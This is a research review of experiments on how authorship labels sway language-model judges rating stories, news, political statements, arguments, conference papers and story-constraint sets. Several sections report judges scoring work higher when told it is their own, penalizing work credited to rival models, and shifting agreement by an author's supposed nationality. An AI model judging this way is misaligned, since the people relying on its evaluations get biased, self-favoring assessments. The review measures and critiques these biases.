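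The judges chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. The 25.8-point difference between true and swapped labels is smaller than in the first study but still large. In log-odds, it is 1.06, compared with 1.44 in the first study. Relative to no labels, true labels lowered the log-odds of choosing the AI text by 0.59, and swapped labels raised them by 0.47. As in the first study, the drop was somewhat larger than the rise, so a small real asymmetry is possible.

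The label effect ranged from −6.7 to +70.0 points across combinations of judge and writer. Each combination was tested on only 30 pairs of texts, so −6.7 points is a net change of two choices, which is weak evidence that any model favors an AI label. The +70.0 points is a net change of 21 choices, too many to dismiss as noise.

The effect depended more on the judge than on the writer. When Cohere's Command R was the judge, the average effect was 54.8 points, more than twice the overall figure. The largest average effect for any writer was 30.5 points, for Llama 3.3 70B. Leaving out any one writer kept the overall effect between 25.5 and 26.4 points, while leaving out one judge could lower it to 23.6.

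Every judge saw the same pairs under both sets of labels. Reversing the labels changed the chosen text in 1,899 of 5,846 cases (32.5%), and in the rest the judge chose the same text both times. Combined with the net shift of 25.8 points, this means that the judge chose whichever text was labeled human in about 29% of cases, and whichever was labeled AI in about 3%. The judges' brief written reasons changed along with their verdicts.

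### Authorship or prestige?

The original labels differ in prestige as well as authorship, and "written" sounds more respectable than "generated". Chae and colleagues cite Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), who found that models favored expert sources most, followed by human, LLM, and unknown sources. If that ranking holds here, some of the label effect comes from a preference for experts rather than for humans in general.

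The Queneau label might even be reasonable evidence. The instructions to the models named Queneau as the author of "Notation" in all three conditions, and the styles had his titles. As the inventor of the exercise, he could be expected to know best what a "Noble" or "Animism" version should be like. A judge's preference for his label could therefore reflect deference to the book's author rather than to humans in general.

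Haverals and Martin also ran replications with other labels. One compared "an award-winning AI" with "a human", so only the AI label carried prestige, and another used the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". They repeated the plain-label version with the temperature set to zero, which turns off the random variation in a model's answers. The shares are again percentages of choices for GPT-4's passage.

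| Labels | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect (points) | Total shift (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queneau / GPT-4 | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 | 1.44 |
| Human / award-winning AI | 49.5 | 41.0 | 60.6 | 19.6 | 0.79 |
| Human-authored / AI-authored | 49.7 | 39.6 | 62.7 | 23.1 | 0.94 |
| The same, temperature zero | 50.5 | 37.4 | 61.2 | 23.8 | 0.97 |

The replications show that prestige can't be the whole explanation. If the models had judged only by prestige, they would have preferred the passage attributed to an award-winning AI, but they still leaned toward the one attributed to an unnamed human. Haverals and Martin overstate the result when they call the new effects comparable in size to the original. The effect fell by about a third with plain labels, so the names and wording of the first labels probably account for a substantial part of the 34.3 points.

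Nearly all of the decrease came from the true-label condition, where the share for GPT-4's passages rose by 8 to 11 points once Queneau's name was removed. In the swapped-label condition, it fell by only 1 to 4 points. The name seems to have helped Queneau's real passages much more than GPT-4's imitations, since removing it should have changed both conditions by similar amounts if it had helped both equally. The name may have been more believable on the texts he actually wrote, perhaps because those texts were familiar to the models, but Haverals and Martin did not test this.

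Haverals and Martin also ran the replications only on models. The record of their data, *Attribution Bias in Literary Style Evaluation* (2026), lists the relabeled runs among the model files, with dates in September 2025, and no matching data from people. The ratio of 2.5 therefore applies only to the original labels. With plain labels, the ratio would still be 2.5 if people's reaction also fell by a third, and 1.7 (23.1 / 13.7) if their reaction stayed the same.

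The lower figure may be more accurate. About 69% of participants were unfamiliar with *Exercises in Style*, and their label effect was 13.4 points, almost the same as the 13.7 for the whole group. Queneau's reputation apparently had little influence on people's choices, so removing his name might not change them much. But even readers who have never heard of Queneau can infer from "transl. Wright" that he is a published author. The human label may also have been worded slightly differently for people than for the models, since a caption describing the participants' screen gives it as "Original Queneau (transl. Wright)".

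### One book, which the models may have read

Every human text in both studies comes from a single translation of one book by Queneau. The second study varied the AI writer fourteen ways but kept the same human writer. Removing any single style from the first study leaves the ratio of models to people between 2.33 and 2.68, so no one style produced the result. This check doesn't show whether the result holds for other books, and Queneau's texts are unusual because they are short, playful and often deliberately hard to read.

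The even split in the blind condition may be specific to these texts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge rated stories without being told their source. It strongly favored the AI-written ones and gave all of them perfect scores on several qualities, including originality. If a judge prefers AI prose that strongly, the same label might change far fewer of its choices.

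*Exercises in Style* has also been in print in English since 1958, so the models' training data probably included parts of it, or discussions of it. A model that recognizes Queneau's passage is not really judging it blind. It may also give less weight to a label that credits the passage to GPT-4, in which case swapping the labels would have a larger effect on a new, unpublished text. Familiarity might also raise the human text's score in the blind condition, which would hide a general preference for AI prose.

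Haverals and Martin asked people whether they knew the book but report no such check on the models. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, used a method that could serve as part of that check. It searched AI-written stories for long runs of words that also appeared in the matching human stories, and flagged 352 of 50,672 comparisons, or 0.7%. The same search would show whether GPT-4 borrowed from Wright's translation. Finding out whether the judges recognized Queneau's passages would take a different test, such as asking them to name the author or continue the text.

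The judges are also old. The newest date from the first half of 2025, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which reacted most strongly to labels, was outdated even then. Haverals and Martin argue that an effect shared by so many models is probably an intrinsic feature of LLMs built on the transformer, the standard design. Results from newer models count against this. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon give four of his own unpublished texts a score out of 10 for writing quality. He kept each text the same but varied the file name, which credited an AI model, a person or no one.

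Compared with a neutral name or the name Sergey, an AI name lowered the average score by 0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The direction could also differ between texts. Claude scored one of the four lower under an AI name and the other three higher, which is another reason not to generalize from a single book.

Popov's test found a shift of 0.1 or 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This does not prove that current models react less strongly to labels than the 2025 models did, because the test also differed in design from the Queneau experiment. It put the hint in a file name, which is weaker than a label directly above a passage, and "from Claude" need not mean that Claude wrote the text. The models also scored one text at a time, while those in the Queneau experiment had to choose between texts, which magnifies slight preferences.

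## Does the penalty for an AI label appear in other kinds of text?

Language models also give other kinds of text lower scores when they are labeled as AI-written, but the penalty is usually small and can disappear when the text is labeled as only AI-assisted. Five experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this on stories, a news article, political statements, online arguments and scientific papers. In each experiment, the model scored one text at a time, and the same text appeared under different labels.

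### Stories

In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) had ChatGPT write three children's stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl. They asked four models to judge each story when it was attributed to a human, to an AI, and to a human and an AI together. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024 or early 2025. Each model filled in a 19-question form 100 times for every combination of story and label, which made 3,600 completed forms.

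The questions covered the reading experience, literary value, and whether the story contained violence or discrimination, which the researchers had told ChatGPT to include. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Question | Human label | Human and AI | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful (1–7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Exciting (1–7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Boring (1–7) | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
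| Could win a literary prize (1–5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should be taught in schools (1–5) | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |
| Contains body-shaming (% yes) | 65.0 | 62.6 | 62.0 |
| Suitable for children (% yes) | 87.2 | 88.6 | 86.2 |

The models rated the same stories as less beautiful, less exciting and more boring under the AI label. Stories with the mixed label usually scored close to human-labeled ones on reading experience. They scored about halfway between human-labeled and AI-labeled ones on literary value.

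The largest drop, 0.74 points on a five-point scale, was on whether the story could win a literary prize. But juries may well hold AI authorship against a story, so a model could predict a lower chance of winning without rating the story itself any lower. The same applies to whether critics would consider the story important, where the drop was 0.68 points. The adjective ratings are better evidence of a bias in the models' own judgment, and most of them changed less.

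The effect also varied widely between models. The AI label lowered the prize rating by 1.65 points for Gemini, 0.67 for GPT-4o mini, 0.34 for Gemma and 0.32 for Llama, so Gemini accounts for more than half of the overall drop.

The labels hardly changed the models' answers to yes-or-no questions about content. Rospocher and colleagues suggest that these questions are more objective than questions of taste, and that models answer them by applying set criteria. The answer format could also explain the result. Gemini and Gemma found body-shaming in nearly every completion and GPT-4o mini in almost none, which left little room for a label to shift their answers. Only Llama's answers were mixed, and it reported body-shaming in 60.7% of completions under the human label and 52.2% under the AI label. A rating scale might have revealed similar shifts in the other models.

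The models also rated how inclusive the story was "considering the stated authorship". Their average rating was 0.25 points lower under the AI label, but this is weak evidence of bias because they were told to consider the author.

Every completion carried a label, so the experiment can't show whether the human label raised the scores or the AI label lowered them. The margins of error are narrow because each model answered the same questions about the same three stories hundreds of times. They reflect how consistent the models were on those stories and are little guide to how the models would treat other stories.

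### A news article

*Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder label on a human-written health news article. Half of the versions carried the line "This article was created with assistance from Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools." All versions carried another line giving the date of the statistics, so readers who didn't see the AI label still saw a note. The researchers also varied the author's photo, name, pronouns and biography to suggest one of three races and one of three genders, which gave 18 versions in total.

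Each of 1,970 people read one version and used seven-point scales to rate its trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and writing quality, and how likely they were to share it. Two models, GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 7B, each rated every version 70 times, with varied prompts.

The disclosure lowered GPT-4o mini's ratings by 0.112 points and Qwen's by 0.133. People's ratings also fell by a statistically significant amount, and Cheong and colleagues report that all the penalties were below 0.15 points. The human figure may slightly understate how people who noticed the disclosure reacted, because about a fifth of the participants later misremembered whether their article had one.

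GPT-4o mini was also a judge in the Verona study, where the label usually had about as small an effect on its ratings. Replacing the human label with the AI label changed its average rating by less than 0.1 points on seven of the nine adjectives, but lowered its prize rating by 0.67. The label can therefore seem to have almost no effect or a strong effect on the same model's ratings of the same stories, depending on the question.

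The author's race and gender also affected the models' ratings, but had no measurable effect on people's. Without the disclosure, GPT-4o mini rated the article 0.137 points higher under a Black author than under an Asian one, and Qwen rated it 0.133 points higher under a woman than under a man. With the disclosure, these preferences mostly disappeared, so ratings fell most for the authors a model had favored. Cheong and colleagues suspect that training against prejudice taught the models to favor these groups, and that this preference does not hold when the context changes, but their data can't confirm this explanation.

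The main limitation is that the test used only one article. Hundreds of ratings can show that a model scores this article lower when it includes the line, but the effect might differ in size or direction for other articles. The line is also vague, since "assistance" could mean anything from a spelling check to a full draft.

### Political and health statements

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, measured agreement instead of quality. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral's large model) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, climate policy and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800 statements.

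The same four models then rated how much they agreed with every statement, from 0 to 1. Each model rated each statement ten times, once without a source and once under each of nine labels: "a person", a person from France, China or the USA, an unspecified LLM, and each of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 assessments.

Only the unspecified "LLM" label isolates the effect of AI authorship. The labels that named a model also named its country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", so a change in score could be a reaction to the country. In one case, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 50% with no source and 0% when the statement was labeled as its own. The reason in its output was that the statement contradicted the One-China policy.

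The preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports changes from the blind condition. The table shows them in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Judge | "An LLM", all topics | "A person from China", international politics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.53 | −24.43 |
| Grok 2 | −0.34 | −14.22 |
| Mistral | −0.85 | −4.51 (not significant) |
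| o3-mini | +0.60 | −2.64 |

The LLM label had a tiny effect, which was statistically significant only because each average rests on thousands of ratings. The difference between AI and human authors was even smaller, because the label "a person" moved every judge's scores in the same direction as the LLM label. The "a person" label raised o3-mini's agreement by 0.67 points, slightly more than the LLM label did, and slightly lowered the other judges' agreement. Much of the change may come from naming any source.

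Attributing statements to a Chinese person lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.18 points across all 24 topics. This drop was about twelve times as large as the LLM label's, though the two columns cover different topics. The effect depended heavily on the topic. There was no visible effect on environmental topics, and DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese person.

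This pattern suggests that the models were checking whether the opinion suited the supposed author. DeepSeek's agreement with another statement, which supported Taiwan's independence, was 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Similarly, an American label lowered Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal public healthcare from 95% to 0%, on the grounds that the proposal did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models took on the view they expected of the author and judged the statement from that view.

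In AlphaGalileo's press release, *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, Spitale describes the lower scores for AI sources as "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". That is a strong phrase for differences of less than one point out of 100, especially since o3-mini gave AI sources higher scores. The release also reports that DeepSeek's agreement fell by "up to 75 percent" on topics like Taiwan, but the average drop over the three topics in international politics was about 24 points.

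### Arguments with logical fallacies

An argument's logic is easier to check than its appeal, because everything needed to judge it is in the text. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) used comments on news articles. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, and half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. The researchers told each of 505 participants one of four things about who wrote the comments, or nothing. Each participant rated the logic of 32 comments from 1 to 5.

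OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same five conditions. The table shows the average ratings across the three models.

| Label | People, flawed | People, sound | Models, flawed | Models, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 3.87 | 2.42 | 3.38 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.77 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.86 | 2.43 | 3.30 |
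| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.88 | 2.36 | 3.18 |
| AI | 2.53 | 3.81 | 2.35 | 3.12 |

People rated flawed arguments almost a point higher when they believed a human had written them, with or without AI help. The AI label barely changed ratings compared with no label, so in this experiment people gave human authors a bonus but did not penalize AI. The bonus applied only to flawed arguments. A general preference for human authors should also have raised ratings of sound arguments, which had room to rise.

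Nahar and colleagues think the human labels encouraged people to rely on the source instead of examining the argument. People who saw these labels finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which fits that account. They also trusted the commenter more, with an average rating of 3.69 out of 5 with the human label, 2.93 with the AI label and 2.83 with no label.

The models' ratings changed much less, and Nahar and colleagues call them largely stable. Their statistics appear contradictory, though, because the labels had a significant effect on the models' ratings in an overall test (F = 7.16, p < 0.001), but no comparison between two labels was significant.

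F compares the differences between the label averages with the differences that chance variation would produce, so it should be near 1 if labels have no effect. The overall test pools the three models and both kinds of comment, which gives 288 averaged ratings per label. The tests of label pairs split the data by model and type of comment into six groups, each with only 48 ratings per label. Correcting for ten comparisons makes a difference between two labels even harder to detect.

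In all six groups, the average was lower under the AI label than under the human label:

| Model | Flawed comments | Sound comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.04 | −0.33 |

The average gap is 0.20 points, with a standard error of about 0.05 estimated from the published F value, so chance is an unlikely explanation. By the same rough calculation, a gap within one group would have to reach about 0.3 points to be significant after the correction, which is close to the largest gap observed. The separate tests were too weak to detect an effect of 0.20 points, so their nonsignificant results are not evidence that the models ignored the labels.

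The models' ratings also followed a different pattern from people's. Compared with no label, the AI label lowered the models' ratings by an average of 0.16 points, while the human label raised them by only 0.04.

Even so, "stable" fairly describes how well the models told good arguments from bad ones. With no label, people rated sound comments 1.47 points above flawed ones, and a human label cut that difference to 0.42. For the models, the difference stayed between 0.77 and 0.96 under every label, with no significant variation (F = 1.22). The AI label made the models slightly harsher but did not clearly make them worse at spotting fallacies.

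The comments were short and covered fairly neutral subjects, such as digital rights and the environment. Labels might matter more in longer arguments or on more divisive subjects.

### Scientific papers

From 2027, the machine-learning conference ICLR requires every submission to include a statement of how its authors used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) replaced only the body of that statement in 150 real submissions. The versions ranged from no AI use to AI having developed the ideas, done the research and written the paper. Intermediate versions described AI help with writing, code or research, or an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments while the authors reviewed each step.

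Five of the six reviewers were language models, and each gave ratings both with and without writing a review first. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model that gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Together they produced 23,652 reviews. The table shows how much the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, changed from the version with no AI use. Where there are two figures, the first is for a rating alone and the second is for a rating after a written review.

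| Reviewer | Writing help | AI agent | AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 / +0.05 | −0.13 / −0.04 | −0.45 / −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 / +0.03 | −0.19 / −0.13 | −0.37 / −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 / +0.13 | −0.14 / −0.03 | −4.12 / −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 / −0.07 | −0.09 / +0.03 | −0.42 / −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 / −0.03 | −0.48 / −0.32 | −0.52 / −0.43 |

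No reviewer significantly penalized AI help with writing, code or research. None of the 95% intervals for these differences extended more than 0.21 points below zero, so any penalty was probably no larger than that. Jev, Sonnet and Argon significantly penalized the agent statement, and every reviewer significantly penalized the AI-author statement.

Argon penalized an AI agent almost as much as an AI author, while Flash hardly reacted to the agent. When Flash gave only a rating, the AI-author statement lowered its average from about 8 (accept) to about 4 (borderline reject). Writing a review first shrank that penalty to about half a point. It also shrank most of the other penalties, perhaps because the reviewer then had its own assessment of the paper to draw on.

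A reviewer might have good reason to doubt experiments that an AI ran. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence more closely, but these reviewers lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. The reply is strongest when the paper contains enough detail to check. A reviewer that can't rerun an experiment has to trust some of what the paper reports, so who ran the experiment may be relevant.

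#### From a lower rating to a rejection

To find out whether these penalties could change decisions, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference with a single AI reviewer. All 150 papers started with the no-AI statement, and the conference accepted the top-rated 27.4%, matching ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate. They then gave one accepted paper at a time the agent statement and had the AI review it again. The paper lost its place if its new rating was below that of the best-rated rejected paper.

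Reviewers are inconsistent, so an accepted paper can lose its place on a second review even when nothing has changed. To account for this, the researchers also had each accepted paper reviewed again under the no-AI statement and subtracted the share that lost their places that way. When the models gave only a rating, an extra 18% of accepted papers lost their places under the agent statement with Sonnet, 16% with Argon and 13% with Jev. When the models wrote a review first, the figures were 10% for Sonnet, which was not significant after correction, and 8% for Argon.

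Jev's reviews can also be compared by expected rating, which is the average of the review form's six levels weighted by the probability Jev gives each. The most likely rating must be one of those levels, but the expected rating can lie between them. Under the agent statement, the expected rating fell by an average of 0.44 points and an extra 77% of accepted papers lost their places, compared with 13% using the most likely rating. Many accepted papers were just above the cutoff, so even a small drop in expected rating took them below it.

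These figures are for a conference where only one paper reports using an AI agent. If every paper did so and lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change. In the researchers' sample of real statements, 24 of 160 reported that AI had done research work largely on its own. Real conferences also combine several reviews with the judgment of a senior member, which would probably reduce the effect of any one biased reviewer.

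#### One wording for each level

The experiment used only one wording for each level of AI use, so the wording may have caused part of the penalties. The AI-author statement not only gives the AI a different role but is also the only statement of AI use without a sentence in which the authors take responsibility for the content. A reviewer could reasonably mark a paper down because nobody is accountable for it. The agent statement is blunter than most real ones, which tend to say that the AI "assisted".

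A change as small as naming the agent's model can considerably alter the penalty. Jev's expected rating fell by 0.44 points for an unnamed agent, 0.73 for ChatGPT, 0.32 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. The difference between ChatGPT and Claude, 0.41 points, is nearly as large as the penalty for the unnamed agent.

The no-AI statement probably didn't raise scores, because papers that reported writing help scored about the same as papers with that statement. The experiment couldn't test this directly, since every version included a statement.

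### Why do the results differ so much?

The five experiments used different scales, so their effects are easier to compare as percentages of each scale's range.

| Text | Labels compared | Effect (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, "beautiful" | AI and human | −7.0 |
| Stories, literary prize | AI and human | −18.5 |
| News article | AI help and no mention | −1.9 and −2.2 |
| Political and health statements | LLM and no label | −0.9 to +0.6 |
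| Arguments, logic | AI and human | −5.1 |
| Papers | AI help and no AI | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Papers | AI agent and no AI | −4.8 to +0.3 |
| Papers | AI author and no AI | −41.2 to −2.2 |

Subjectivity explains less of the label's effect than one might expect. Labels changed agreement with political opinions, where there is no right answer, less than they changed ratings of logic. The effect may depend more on whether authorship seems relevant to the question. A jury might care who wrote a story, and a reviewer might care who ran an experiment, but the case for vaccine mandates is the same whoever makes it. The Chinese label fits this idea, since it had its largest effects where the models connected the author's nationality with the opinion. Nahar and colleagues also think that the task matters, and contrast their result with the label effects that Sun and colleagues found in trust ratings.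 This is still a guess, because none of these five studies deliberately varied the relevance of authorship.

**The age of the models** doesn't explain the differences in results either. The Verona study used the oldest language models and found clear penalties, while AI assistance didn't affect the judgments of the 2026 models in the peer-review study. But those newer models still penalized AI authors, and Argon, Google's newest, penalized an AI agent more than any other language model did. Popov's file-name test also found small shifts in both directions among current models. No experiment gave old and new models the same texts and labels, so it is possible but unproven that the penalty has gradually declined.

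**The degree of AI involvement** has the best support, because three of the experiments varied it while keeping the text fixed. In the peer-review study, no reviewers penalized the text when the label mentioned AI assistance, some did when it mentioned an agent, and all did when it named an AI author. Compared with no label, the models that judged arguments lowered their ratings by 0.03 points for a human with AI assistance, 0.13 for an AI with human assistance and 0.16 for an AI alone. In the Verona study, text with the mixed label usually scored between text with the other two labels, although Llama often rated it highest.

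The small penalty for AI help in the news experiment is compatible with the lack of one in peer review if the true penalty is very small. The penalties in the news experiment were about 2% of the scale, and the peer-review results could not rule out an effect of up to 2.1% for every reviewer.

In the Queneau experiment, swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34 percentage points. Having models choose instead of score probably explains much of the contrast with that result. A swap changes both labels at once, and choices magnify slight preferences. In the simulated conference, a drop of only 0.44 points on a ten-point scale was enough for most of the accepted papers to lose their places when a precise ranking decided the outcome.

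## When true author and stated author vary independently, which one moves the score?

An experiment can compare the influence of the true and stated authors only if it varies both, so that each writer's texts appear under several names. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4o (the model then behind ChatGPT), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

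### Famous names on blog posts

Each model wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. All three then chose the best post for each title under four conditions. The posts carried no names in one condition and their true authors' names in another. In the other two, Saraf and colleagues rotated the names. One rotation put Gemini's name on ChatGPT's posts, Claude's name on Gemini's posts and ChatGPT's name on Claude's posts, and the other rotated the names in the opposite direction. The table gives the percentage of choices in which each judge picked its own post.

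| Judge | No names | True names | First rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 44.7 | 25.8 (as "Gemini") |
| Gemini | 45.3 | 11.3 | 51.4 (as "Claude") |
| Claude | 46.7 | 60.0 | 54.2 (as "ChatGPT") |

Without names, each judge picked its own posts 12 to 17 percentage points more often than chance. Changing the name on the same posts had a much larger effect. Gemini picked its own posts 11.3% of the time under its own name and 51.4% under Claude's. Claude picked its own posts 60.0% of the time under its own name and 18.5% in the second rotation, when they carried Gemini's name. The names had less effect when the judges scored the posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness, and no rating moved by more than 12% of the scale.

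The stated author clearly affected these choices more than the true author did, but the names carry reputations as well as indicating authorship, as Queneau's did. When Claude favors posts under its own name, it may be favoring itself or a well-regarded product. *BiasScope* (2026), a catalog of biases in LLM judges, lists this brand effect as a separate bias, in which a judge scores identical text differently depending on whether it carries a famous model's name or an anonymous identifier.

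In the first rotation, Gemini and Claude most often picked posts that carried a rival's name, which seems to contradict Saraf and colleagues' claim that judges favored posts they took to be their own. The reputation of the named model explains the results better, since each judge picked its own posts least often when those posts carried Gemini's name. A post's votes also depend on the labels on competing posts, as in a choice between two texts. In the first rotation, Claude's posts may have gained votes partly because ChatGPT's posts carried Gemini's name.

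### Judging selections that contain no prose

Chae and colleagues designed an experiment that avoids both brand names and prose style. Their labels were "your own selection" and "another language model", and the judges scored sets of story constraints instead of texts. Each constraint is a single sentence that describes an event, a character, a setting or a style.

Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were each given the same pool of 200 constraints and picked the 20 they considered most useful for writing one story. Each model did this 30 times, which gave 300 sets. The constraints were prewritten, so no set contained its selector's own wording. The models still had recognizable habits. A simple classifier that compared each set with the five most similar ones identified the model that had picked it 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

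The same ten models scored the sets from 1 to 7 on four scales: originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the constraints depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling). In a blind round, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. Much of this gap reflected the quality of the sets. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best.

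After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the severity of each judge, judges gave their own sets an average bonus of 0.18 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave almost every set one of two neighboring scores. Without these two judges, the average bonus was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06).

#### How the regression separates label from source

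For the labeled round, Chae and colleagues built 40 pairs for each judge. Each pair contained one of the judge's own sets and one of another model's sets, which the judge had scored almost equally in the blind round. The averages differed by at most 0.25 points, and the scores on each scale by at most 1 point. The judge then scored every set three times under each label, which made 4,800 evaluations in all. The regression was:

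score = β₀ + β_L × label + β_A × actual + β_LA × (label × actual) + adjustments

Here "label" is 1 for "your own selection" and 0 for "another language model", and "actual" is 1 if the judge really made the selection and 0 if it did not. The adjustments allow for differences in severity between judges and in quality between sets. The coefficients can be read from the four average scores:

| True source | "Another language model" | "Your own selection" |
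|---|---|---|
| Another model | 4.48 | 4.91 |
| The judge | 4.50 | 4.92 |

- β₀ = 4.48 is the score of another model's set with a true label.
- β_L = 4.91 − 4.48 = 0.43 is the effect of changing the label on that set to "your own selection".
- β_A = 4.50 − 4.48 = 0.02 is the effect of the true source when both sets carry the label "another language model".
- β_LA = (4.92 − 4.50) − (4.91 − 4.48) = −0.01 is the interaction, meaning how much more the label moves the judge's own sets than other models' sets.

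Only the label effect was statistically significant. It equaled about 7% of the scale's range and was larger for originality (0.53) and dimensionality (0.57) than for coherence (0.29) and tellability (0.32).

The study found no effect of the true source partly because of its design. Chae and colleagues matched the sets on each judge's blind scores, so they expected the true-source effect (β_A) to be near zero and used it to check that the matching had worked. The blind round is better evidence that the true source mattered little on average. The interaction shows that a false label moved scores as much as a true one, so there is no sign that the judges noticed when a label was wrong.

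#### Shifts from the blind baseline

Chae and colleagues split the 0.43 points into a bonus and a penalty by comparing each labeled score with the same judge's blind score for the same set. The table gives the average shifts in points. All are statistically significant except the three marked "n.s."

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
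| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (n.s.) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (n.s.) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges scored the same sets higher under the self-label than under the other-label. On average, the self-label raised scores by 0.15 points and the other-label lowered them by 0.28, so about two-thirds of the 0.43-point gap was a penalty for work attributed to another model. This split is less certain than the gap itself because the experiment had no placebo label.

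### Why a dislike of AI authorship cannot explain both labels

The labels "your own selection" and "another language model" both attribute the work to an AI, since the judge is a language model. Eight of the ten judges gave higher scores under "your own selection". Only Llama 4 Maverick, which had barely distinguished between sets in the blind round, gave lower scores under both labels. A general dislike of AI authorship should have lowered the other judges' scores under both labels too.

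A dislike of AI work could still be part of the explanation. Suppose any AI label lowers the score by 0.28 points, and judges add 0.43 points for work labeled as their own. The self-label would then raise the score by a net 0.15 points, as observed. But the same figures would appear if judges marked down everyone's work except their own, whether the author was an AI or a person. A third label, such as "a person's selection", would distinguish these explanations. If scores under it stayed near the blind baseline, the penalty would be specific to AI, but if they fell by about 0.28 points, the penalty would apply to people's work too.

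The self-label also went beyond authorship by describing the set as the judge's own selection, "made earlier as most useful for writing a single fictional narrative". This implied that the judge had already approved of these constraints, so a low score would have contradicted its earlier choice.

### The same labels on research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the labeled test on ordinary prose. Each of the ten models wrote three research proposals on each of three topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote all 90 in one style. The judges scored the proposals from 1 to 10, and the researchers paired proposals whose blind overall scores differed by no more than half a point. The table shows how much higher or lower the same proposals scored under the self-label than under the other-label.

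| Scale | Label effect (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.20 | < 0.001 |
| Novelty | +0.24 | 0.003 |
| Excitement | +0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.05 | 0.202 |
| Feasibility | −0.12 | 0.016 |

The true source again had no significant effect, and neither did its interaction with the label. The overall label effect was about 2% of the scale's range, less than a third of the corresponding percentage for story constraints. The proposals contained more to assess, which may be why the labels had less influence.

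The judges rated the same proposal as less feasible when told it was their own. Chae and colleagues conclude that a self-label does not simply make a judge more generous. Novel ideas often look harder to carry out, so a judge that rates a proposal as more novel may also rate it as less feasible. The evidence for the drop in feasibility is fairly weak, because the experiment tested five scales and a p-value of 0.016 is more likely to arise by chance in one of five tests than in a single test.

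Self-labels can also have little effect. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model it had written something typically changed its average ratings by less than half a point out of ten.

### Full texts under different file names

Popov's first file-name study used four texts he had written himself, so every AI name on them was false. The judges did not consistently favor texts that carried their own names. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the texts 0.04 points lower under its own name than under the names of the two rival models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.10 lower, while Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.05 higher.

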